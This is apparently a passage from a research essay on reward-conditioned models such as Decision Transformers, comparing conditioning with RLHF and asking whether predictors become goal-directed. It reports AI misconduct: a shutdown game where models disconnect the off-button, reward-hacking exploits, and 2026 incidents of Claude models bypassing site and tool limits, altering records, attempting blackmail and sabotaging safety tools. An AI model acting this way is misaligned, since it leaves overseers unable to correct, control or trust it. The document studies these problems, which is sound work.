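$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \log Z - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The left side is reward minus the penalty. Since $\log Z$ is the same for every policy, the right side is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. A penalty of $\lambda$ times the KL divergence gives weights of $e^{R/\lambda}$ instead.

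A Decision Transformer that also predicts returns can produce this policy by drawing a return $g$ with probability proportional to $P(g)e^g$, then acting conditioned on $g$. This matches reward maximisation exactly only if the environment is deterministic, because otherwise the weighting also favours lucky episodes.

RLHF normally includes a KL penalty, so in the ideal case one form of conditioning produces exactly the same result as RLHF, the method it was meant to improve on. Any advantage in the model's behaviour has to come from conditioning on less than the maximum reward.

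### Learning from the model's own attempts

*Online Decision Transformer* (Zheng, Zhang and Grover, 2022) removed the limit set by the recordings. The model first trains offline as usual, and the best recorded trajectories go into a buffer. It then plays a complete episode, which replaces the oldest one in the buffer, and trains on the updated buffer before playing again. To try new things, it samples actions from a predicted distribution, and a constraint keeps that distribution from becoming too narrow.

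Each new episode gets the return it actually earned, whatever return the program asked for. Without this relabelling, performance soon stalled. The real returns are what allow the model to improve. If it simply trained on its own samples, the average update would be zero:

$$\sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau)=\nabla_\theta\sum_\tau\pi_\theta(\tau)=\nabla_\theta 1=0 .$$

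The Online Decision Transformer's total score over eight locomotion datasets rose from 555 to 605 after 200,000 steps of online play. The score of IQL, a value-based method, rose from 592 to 598 with the same amount of play. Hopper with medium-quality data accounted for about 60% of the Online Decision Transformer's gain, rising from 67.0 to 97.5, while HalfCheetah scores hardly changed.

The safety argument gets weaker as the model's own episodes replace the human ones. On the locomotion tasks the buffer held 1,000 trajectories, so after 1,000 new episodes none of the original data would remain. A strategy the model found by accident would then be part of the behaviour it imitates.

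Supporters of conditioning on reward argued that bad behaviour would appear gradually, leaving people time to correct the reward. Suppose a model trained on a buffer of 10,000 episodes is asked for returns in the top 5%, and it finds one exploit with a huge return. The exploit is now one of 500 episodes that match the request. A model that switched to it immediately would predict the other 499 badly, so training should raise the exploit's probability only a little.

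Critics replied that a large model can generalise from a single example, or even from reading a description of an exploit, and might change its behaviour suddenly. Supporters answered that the model learns to resemble past episodes with the requested return, not to seek that return by any means available. That describes the training objective fairly, but exploits can still spread quickly after a slow start. If the model reproduces its data exactly, a request for the top 5% makes the exploit 20 times as common in new episodes as in the buffer. If each new set of episodes replaces the whole buffer, the number of exploits goes from 1 to 20, 400 and 8,000, and after that every episode is an exploit. Inspectors who checked a random 1% of episodes would probably see none in the first new buffer, about four in the second and about 80 in the third.

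One proposed safeguard reserves half the buffer for the original human data. Under the same assumptions, the exploit still becomes ten times as common at each replacement, and once it fills the top 5% of the buffer, every new episode uses it. The reserve delays this outcome but does not prevent it. The delay gives human feedback more time to lower the exploit's reward.

Supporters also proposed experiments. One would use small grid worlds with known traps, such as a tomato-watering task in which the agent can put a bucket on its head so that every tomato looks watered. It would measure how many episodes pass before the agent does this, and whether the change is sudden. Another would use the Atari game Qbert, which has a bug that gives unlimited points. A third would repeat, with a quantilizer, an OpenAI experiment in which training against a fixed reward model produced summaries that people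 disliked. Nobody seems to have published results from these tests.

Supporters of the safety argument preferred a percentile target, which is the more cautious choice. In the Online Decision Transformer paper, Zheng and colleagues tested percentile targets on one task, Hopper. These did worse than always asking for twice an expert's return, and higher percentiles did better than lower ones.

Online training also made the requested return matter less. Before online training, the Hopper model's actual return rose with the requested return until the request reached about 0.85 on the paper's scale. Afterwards, the actual return stopped rising once the request reached about 0.1, so nearly any request produced the same high-scoring behaviour. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the model had narrowed towards a single policy. If so, requesting a modest return would no longer produce modest behaviour,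 which was the main safety advantage of conditioning over maximising.

### Conditioning or RLHF for language models

For language models, the equivalent of a return is a human rating. A developer can put the rating in front of each training text, train the model to predict what follows, and then prompt it with a high rating.

RLHF pushes a model towards whichever outputs score best, whereas conditioning on a high rating is meant to reproduce the full range of highly rated text. This helps when someone wants several different suggestions to choose from. The user can also ask for a high rating that people regularly achieve, which gives less weight to text that exploits the biases of human raters than searching for the highest score does.

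Supporters of conditioning concede that it tends to perform worse, because predicting text at every rating level is harder than producing good text. They also concede that the model still exploits raters somewhat, and more so as the requested rating gets more extreme, and that it is less clear that variety matters for agents acting in the world. Finally, they accept that future training methods may use feedback to change how a model generalises, an approach that suits RLHF better than it suits faithful prediction of a dataset.

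Sceptics asked how the two methods differ, since both produce outputs because of their expected effects. Supporters answered with a thought experiment about two models that give identical answers. Reinforcement learning has trained one to score well on a truthfulness detector that reads its internal activity. The other has only learned to copy the first one's answers. The first will probably score as more truthful, because training has shaped its internal activity to produce a high score, and this makes that model harder to inspect.

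The example gives a reason to care how a model was trained, but it does not show that conditioning leads to better answers. On that question the KL result favours the sceptics, because exponential weighting and penalised reward maximisation lead to the same distribution of outputs. (Whether predictors can lack goals of their own is a separate dispute.)

### Training on labelled text

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested conditioning in language models with 124 million parameters, trained on 3.32 billion tokens. They automatically scored each sentence or line of code in the training data and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They then prompted the model with the "good" marker to generate text. A classifier gave this text an average probability of being toxic of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for text from a model trained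 in the ordinary way.

Conditioning gave the best overall balance of good behaviour and general ability among the five methods tested. Two others weighted the training text by the exponential of its reward, one of them after subtracting a value estimate. Both reduced bad outputs only slightly, and they harmed general ability considerably more than conditioning did. Conditioning matched ordinary training on language-understanding tests but did worse at writing working code.

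Using the labels from the start also helped. On a test of leaking personal information, where lower is better, the score was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels in the second half only, and 0.0023 with labels in roughly the last tenth. But the study does not settle the comparison with RLHF, because Korbak and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty and left it out when the results were not competitive with their other finetuning methods. Their models also remained open to attack. Over ten rounds, another language model wrote increasingly effective hostile prompts, and the rate of bad outputs was still rising at the end.

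In later work with a larger model, *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters and scattered a tag through harmful training text to mark it as something to avoid. During generation, a search procedure discards the half of the candidate continuations most likely to be followed by the tag.

They measured how often models complied with harmful requests after some further training on school maths problems, which tends to undo safety training.

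| Training data | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Harmful text rewritten, plus refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags and tag-guided search | about 8% |
| Raw web text, with tags added only in finetuning | about 30% |

Removing the harmful text made the model less safe, which is similar to the finding that a Decision Transformer learns something from bad episodes. The table does not separate the effect of the tags from that of the search. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when they introduced the rewritten and tagged text. The tag-guided search worked best when this text was included from the start. With ordinary generation, the safest base models came from introducing it 20% or 60% of the way through, after training on safe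 text only.

The strongest evidence that such labels can withstand attack comes from Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*. They start from a weakness of conditioning through the text itself. If $f$ is a property of the text, an ordinary model predicts the next token $x$ by averaging over its guesses about $f$:

$$P(x\mid \text{context})=\sum_f P(x\mid \text{context},f)\,P(f\mid\text{context}).$$

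Anyone who writes part of the context can shift $P(f\mid\text{context})$. Castillo and colleagues therefore give $f$ to their model through a separate channel that the text cannot overwrite. They use 844 features instead of two markers. The features describe the next stretch of text, much as a return-to-go describes the rest of an episode.

In a test of the three-billion-parameter model, another language model wrote additions to the prompt that were meant to remove a requested concept from the replies. The model kept 92% of its original concept score. Two stronger models of similar size, steered by ordinary instructions, kept 26% and 19%. A fairer comparison is a model with extra training in following steering instructions, which kept 85%, so the separate channel accounts for only part of the first model's advantage over those two.

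Its benefit was clearer against an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, which defeated 2 of 37 concepts in the new model and 21 of 47 in the rival. The new model was slightly less capable, scoring 35.0% on a broad knowledge test, compared with 38.6% for a similar model trained without the channel. But an attack that wrote directly into the model's internal layers removed most of the steering.

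## Do predictive models become goal-directed agents?

Every safety argument for conditioning assumes that a model trained to predict remains a predictor. A goal-directed system chooses actions because they bring about some outcome, and it finds new actions when the usual ones stop working. A predictor can look the same from the outside, since a model that predicts chess grandmasters' moves well enough also plays at grandmaster level.

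### The simulator view

In 2022 some alignment researchers proposed calling language models simulators, meaning predictive models that can imitate many agents without being any one of them. They compared such a model to the laws of physics, which govern everything a student does in an exam, though we attribute a wrong answer to the student rather than to those laws. Likewise, a language model can continue a villain's speech and then the detective's reply without having either character's goal.

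On this view, a better predictor doesn't have to produce better agents. It can imitate characters with any goal and any level of skill up to its own limits, including people who are bad at getting what they want.

A network trained to predict accurately need not have accurate prediction as a goal. A system with that goal would have reasons to steer conversations towards predictable text and to stop anyone switching it off. Ordinary training on text encourages neither behaviour, because the network predicts the next word of existing text, the training program corrects it, and its output has no influence on which text comes next.

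*Why simulator AIs want to be active inference AIs* points out that a model's output influences later models through their training data. If a chatbot explains a formula well, people repeat the explanation in papers and blogs, and training the next model on those texts reinforces whatever computation produced the explanation. Over several generations, this favours outputs that spread. No single model has to plan for this, so the loop is more a reason to expect influential text than to expect scheming.

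If the network itself has a goal, its predictions should also be biased towards that goal. A model that only predicts chess players will give bad moves the same probability that real players do, while a model that is trying to win will give them too little. In principle, one can therefore look for agency by comparing predictions with the facts and checking whether the errors favour some outcome. However, a dangerous bias might be too small to distinguish from ordinary error.

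### Two readings of a requested return

The Decision Transformer is a convenient test case because the same trained network plays well or badly depending on the return the user requests. If it had a fixed goal of scoring highly, requesting a low return should not make it play badly.

When the model is given a requested return, it can be understood either as trying to achieve that return or as acting the way players did in past episodes that had it. The safety argument for conditioning depends on the second interpretation.

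A model conditioned on winning can act very differently from a system trying to win. Suppose 99% of recorded players begin by pressing a button that has a 1% chance of destroying them, and half of all surviving players go on to win. Pressing the button is pointless, and a system trying to win would never do it. But almost all the winners pressed it, so a model conditioned on winning presses it 98.99% of the time.

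The gambling task described earlier also fits the second reading, because the model kept gambling even though a safe action would have met the request every time.

Supporters of the simulator view also used the Decision Transformer, which had learned good behaviour from random play, to argue that a predictor can outperform everyone it learned from. This overstates the evidence, because the shortest-path demonstration relied on a prior that favoured short paths as well as the random data.

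### The shutdown game

A 2024 thought experiment applies the second reading to the standard worry that an AI system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. Player 1 tries to score points in a game. Player 2 can press a button that ends the game, and Player 1 can disconnect the button. Player 1's best policy is to disconnect it as soon as possible, and ordinary reinforcement learning would find that policy.

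Let $d$ be the fraction of recorded players who disconnected the button. Let $r$ be the chance of a high score with the button connected, divided by the chance with it disconnected. The reweighting formula then gives

$$P(\text{disconnect}\mid\text{high score})=\frac{d}{d+(1-d)\,r}.$$

If, for illustration, 1% of players disconnected the button ($d=0.01$) and leaving it connected reduces the chance of a high score by 10% ($r=0.9$), then asking for a high score raises the rate of disconnection from 1% to about 1.1%. The model can play well and still leave the button alone, because most of the good players in its data did.

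The result depends heavily on those two numbers. If the recordings came from a system that standard reinforcement learning had already trained to win, most of the players would have disconnected the button, and the model would copy them.

Critics also pointed out that people will ask for scores higher than any in the data, and some of those scores may be almost impossible to reach while the button works. If the requested score is one thousandth as likely with the button connected as with it disconnected, the formula gives a 91% chance that the model disconnects it. So a rare threat that barely affects the score has little effect on the model's behaviour, but an obstacle that keeps nearly every player from the requested score does affect it. If nobody in the data ever disconnected the button, the formula gives zero for any score that some player reached. For a score nobody reached, the formula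 gives no answer, and a real network's behaviour depends on how it generalises.

The defence suggested running the model at a lower temperature, which makes likely actions more likely and unlikely ones less likely. Halving the temperature squares the odds, which would cut 1.1% to about 0.01%. But in the critics' case, it would raise 91% to 99%.

Another objection concerns repeated training. Suppose each round trains a new model only on the winners of the round before. In the mild case, where $r=0.9$, the odds of disconnecting grow by a factor of about 1.1 each time:

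| Rounds | Players who disconnect |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.1% |
| 22 | 9% |
| 44 | 51% |
| 88 | 99% |

If the button halved the chance of a high score, the rate would pass 50% in seven rounds. The Online Decision Transformer is less extreme because it also trains on its failures, but a program that always prompts it for high returns pushes its behavior in the same direction.

Selecting the winners of each round and training the next model to imitate them can produce shutdown avoidance even if no model in the sequence is trying to avoid shutdown. Installing a second off-switch that worked differently would still distinguish a pure imitator from a goal-directed system. The goal-directed system would look for a way to disable the new switch, while the imitator would have no reason to touch it unless its training had taught it something more general about switches.

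### Looking inside small models

Since both readings can fit the same behaviour, some researchers looked for the difference inside the network. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom and Colognese (2023) trained a model with one layer and two attention heads on a small grid world. The player gets a positive reward for reaching a green square, more if it arrives early, and −1 for hitting a wall or one of several randomly moving obstacles. If it does neither, the reward is 0. The training data came from recordings of an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent as it learned the task.

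The model's behaviour changed with the requested return.

| Requested return | Walls | Obstacles | Green square |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | Avoids | Does not avoid | Avoids |
| 0 | Avoids | Avoids | Avoids |
| 0.9 | Avoids | Avoids | Enters |

The achieved return matched the request at −1, at 0 and near 1. In between it was too high, and a request for about 0.3 produced a return of roughly 0.8. The recordings held far more episodes with returns near 0.8 than near 0.3, which is a simpler explanation for the excess than the model having a goal.

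Bloom and Colognese then disabled parts of the network by replacing each part's output with its average. Without one attention head, the model walked into obstacles even when the requested return was 0.9. Without the other, it entered the green square when the requested return was −1, but only from above; a different part of the network kept it out when it approached from the left. This looks like separate rules such as "with this requested return and this object ahead, turn right" rather than one mechanism that computes how to get a return of −1.

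Some of the rules were accidents of how the researchers had encoded the grid. The input represented an obstacle by the number 6 and the goal by 8, and because these values were so close, early versions that learned to avoid obstacles also avoided the goal.

The model received only the current view and the requested return, so it had little opportunity to plan. Finding no planning in it is therefore weak evidence about larger models, and Bloom and Colognese describe the analysis as a proof of concept.

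In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey (2023) studied a larger model on a task that requires memory. The player sees a key or a ball at the start, walks down a corridor, and must turn towards the matching object at the end. The model usually goes to the matching object when asked for a high return, and usually goes to the wrong one when asked for a return of 0.

They found a single direction in the model's internal representation of the scene that recorded whether the first object was a key or a ball. To test this, they added two decoy objects to the first scene, in places where the player might see the starting object from other positions. The decoys mostly had 80 to 90% of the effect of actually swapping the key for the ball. Changing the representation along that direction by hand had a similar effect. It reversed the model's choice in most arrangements, but failed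 to in one when the requested return was high.

So the network had learned a fact that matters for success, and it used that fact to succeed or fail depending on the return requested. This is what we would expect if the simulator view were right, but it doesn't confirm that view, because Bloom and Bailey left for later work the question of how the requested return acts inside the network.

How the model handled mistakes also suggests that it was imitating players rather than pursuing a goal. Its training recordings mixed a competent player with a much more random version of the same player. When someone steered the model off its usual route, it seemed to start imitating the random version, whereas a system trying to reach the right object would have corrected course.

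The longer-term hope was to find a search process inside such a model, meaning a part that compares possible actions by their results, and redirect it towards a different goal. Neither study found such a process.

### Predicting other AI systems

Even a perfect predictor can be dangerous if it predicts the wrong thing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a system that infers what kind of world would have produced the text it is given. The paper proposes using the model to predict careful human work, such as research on AI safety. The danger is that the most likely author of a very good piece of work may not be human. For example, a superb game of chess in 2022 was almost certainly played by a computer, though in 1990 it would have been played by humans.

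The arithmetic is the same as in the shutdown game. Say a model initially assigns a 1% probability to an AI having written a document, and an AI is 100 times as likely as a person to produce the quality the user asks for. Given that request, the model will predict an AI author about half the time. If the AI systems it predicts are malign, its output may be a prediction of text meant to manipulate the reader. This matters even if the model isn't superintelligent, since nobody should take advice from a person of ordinary ability who is doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence.

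After GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, had written an essay on the future of AI, Hubinger and colleagues asked it to complete a sentence naming the author. It answered "an AI writer". When they put the same sentence directly after the title, it answered "Sophia". The model may have recognised its own style, but its training to follow instructions could also have inclined it to call itself an AI.

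Their argument implies that predicting the future is safe if the future contains few malign AI systems and unsafe if it contains many, so the method works best when it is least needed. Their main remedy is to specify human authors in a world without advanced AI, and to ask for no more ability than such people could have. A Decision Transformer lets users finely control how much return they ask for, but a careless user can easily request a return far beyond anything in the data.

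### Whether a predictor survives fine-tuning

Hubinger and colleagues also ask whether training on text produces a predictor at all, since a deceptive agent with some other goal could predict equally well in order to get through training. They think this is less likely for prediction than for most training goals, because once a network has a good model of the world, "predict the next word" takes very little extra information to specify. A goal like "satisfy human preferences" takes much more, which makes it easier for training to settle on a simpler goal that only looks like the intended one.

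Training a network to predict text also does little to make it pursue long-term goals. But people pursue such goals, and a network that predicts people well must contain some machinery for long-term planning. Later training could repurpose that machinery.

This is why RLHF matters to the argument. Hubinger and colleagues give the name "RLHF conditioning hypothesis" to the idea that RLHF leaves the model a predictor and only fixes the condition under which it predicts, for example "a very helpful assistant wrote this". They call the hypothesis plausible but uncertain, and describe two ways it could fail:

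1. RLHF might begin by producing a prediction of a helpful agent. Since the model no longer has to predict anyone else, training could strip away everything except that agent's planning, which would then directly choose the model's actions.
2. A prompt gives the model its condition for free, whereas RLHF has to store the condition in the weights. If the condition is complicated, it may be simpler for the network to store some short goal and work out, case by case, what will earn reward.

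Developers can make the model safer by choosing a better condition if it is still a predictor, but if it has become an agent, a new condition may only change how it pursues its goal.

As possible safeguards, Hubinger and colleagues suggest continuing to train on ordinary text during RLHF and using a KL penalty. In the ideal case, RLHF with a KL penalty produces exactly the reweighted base policy, which appears to support the hypothesis that RLHF only conditions a predictive model. But this equivalence covers only a fully trained model's outputs, not how the network computes them or what it would do in an unfamiliar situation. Practical training also stops well short of the ideal, and fine-tuned models often settle on one way of answering when the reweighted distribution would still include many.

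The Online Decision Transformer gives a small-scale warning, since the requested return had little effect on its behaviour after online training.

### Models trained on tasks

The leading models of 2026 are first trained to predict text. Developers then train them by reinforcement learning, partly on human ratings and partly on tasks such as programming where success is easy to check. In this second stage, the results of the network's actions determine how its weights change, so the argument that its outputs have no consequences during training no longer applies.

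Alexander (2023), in *Janus' simulators*, argued that models trained with RLHF are still simulators, but fixed in the single role of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. If so, such a model's statements about itself are part of the role.

Recent incidents show how determined the character can be. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes cases in which Claude models mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Claude reached data that a site had put behind an access token or a fee, and it used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

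Finding another route when the first one closes is half of the definition of goal-directed behaviour, so within a task these models meet it fairly well. The cases provide little evidence about pure return conditioning, because reinforcement learning on tasks can reward a workaround for succeeding, whereas the original Decision Transformer learned only from the recorded actions of others. They also don't show that reinforcement learning caused the workarounds. Programmers often get around limits on their tools and write about it online, so a faithful imitation of a resourceful programmer might use a link shortener too.

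The goals in such incidents seem to come from the task. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed more serious cases, where Claude took harmful actions during cybersecurity exercises, and found that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercise. They did not hide evidence or coordinate with other agents, and some tried to stop the task. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, though it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. If it had attacked only because it mistook the situation for a game, the edit should have changed its behaviour more.

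In other cases, models acted on aims beyond their task. Anthropic's case studies from summer 2026 include models that went against a user's instructions in order to protect another model or influence an evaluation, for example by altering records or hiding a code change.

Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Anthropic concluded Claude's attempts at blackmail in earlier tests came originally from internet text portraying AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. This is close to what the simulator view would predict, since on that view the model plays an AI as people have written AIs. Anthropic says newer models no longer attempt blackmail.

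A November 2025 Anthropic paper gives reinforcement learning a larger role. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the company trained an experimental model in real coding environments from Claude's development, and the model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools. Nobody had trained or told it to do any of this. The paper attributes the change to reward hacking.

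This result is evidence against the idea that training on tasks leaves a predictor's character unchanged. It is less clearly evidence against the simulator view as a whole. Cheating on code tests does not require sabotaging safety tools, but a certain kind of character would tend to do both. A model might do both because it had learned to play such a character, or because it had learned to pursue reward and treated the safety tools as an obstacle.
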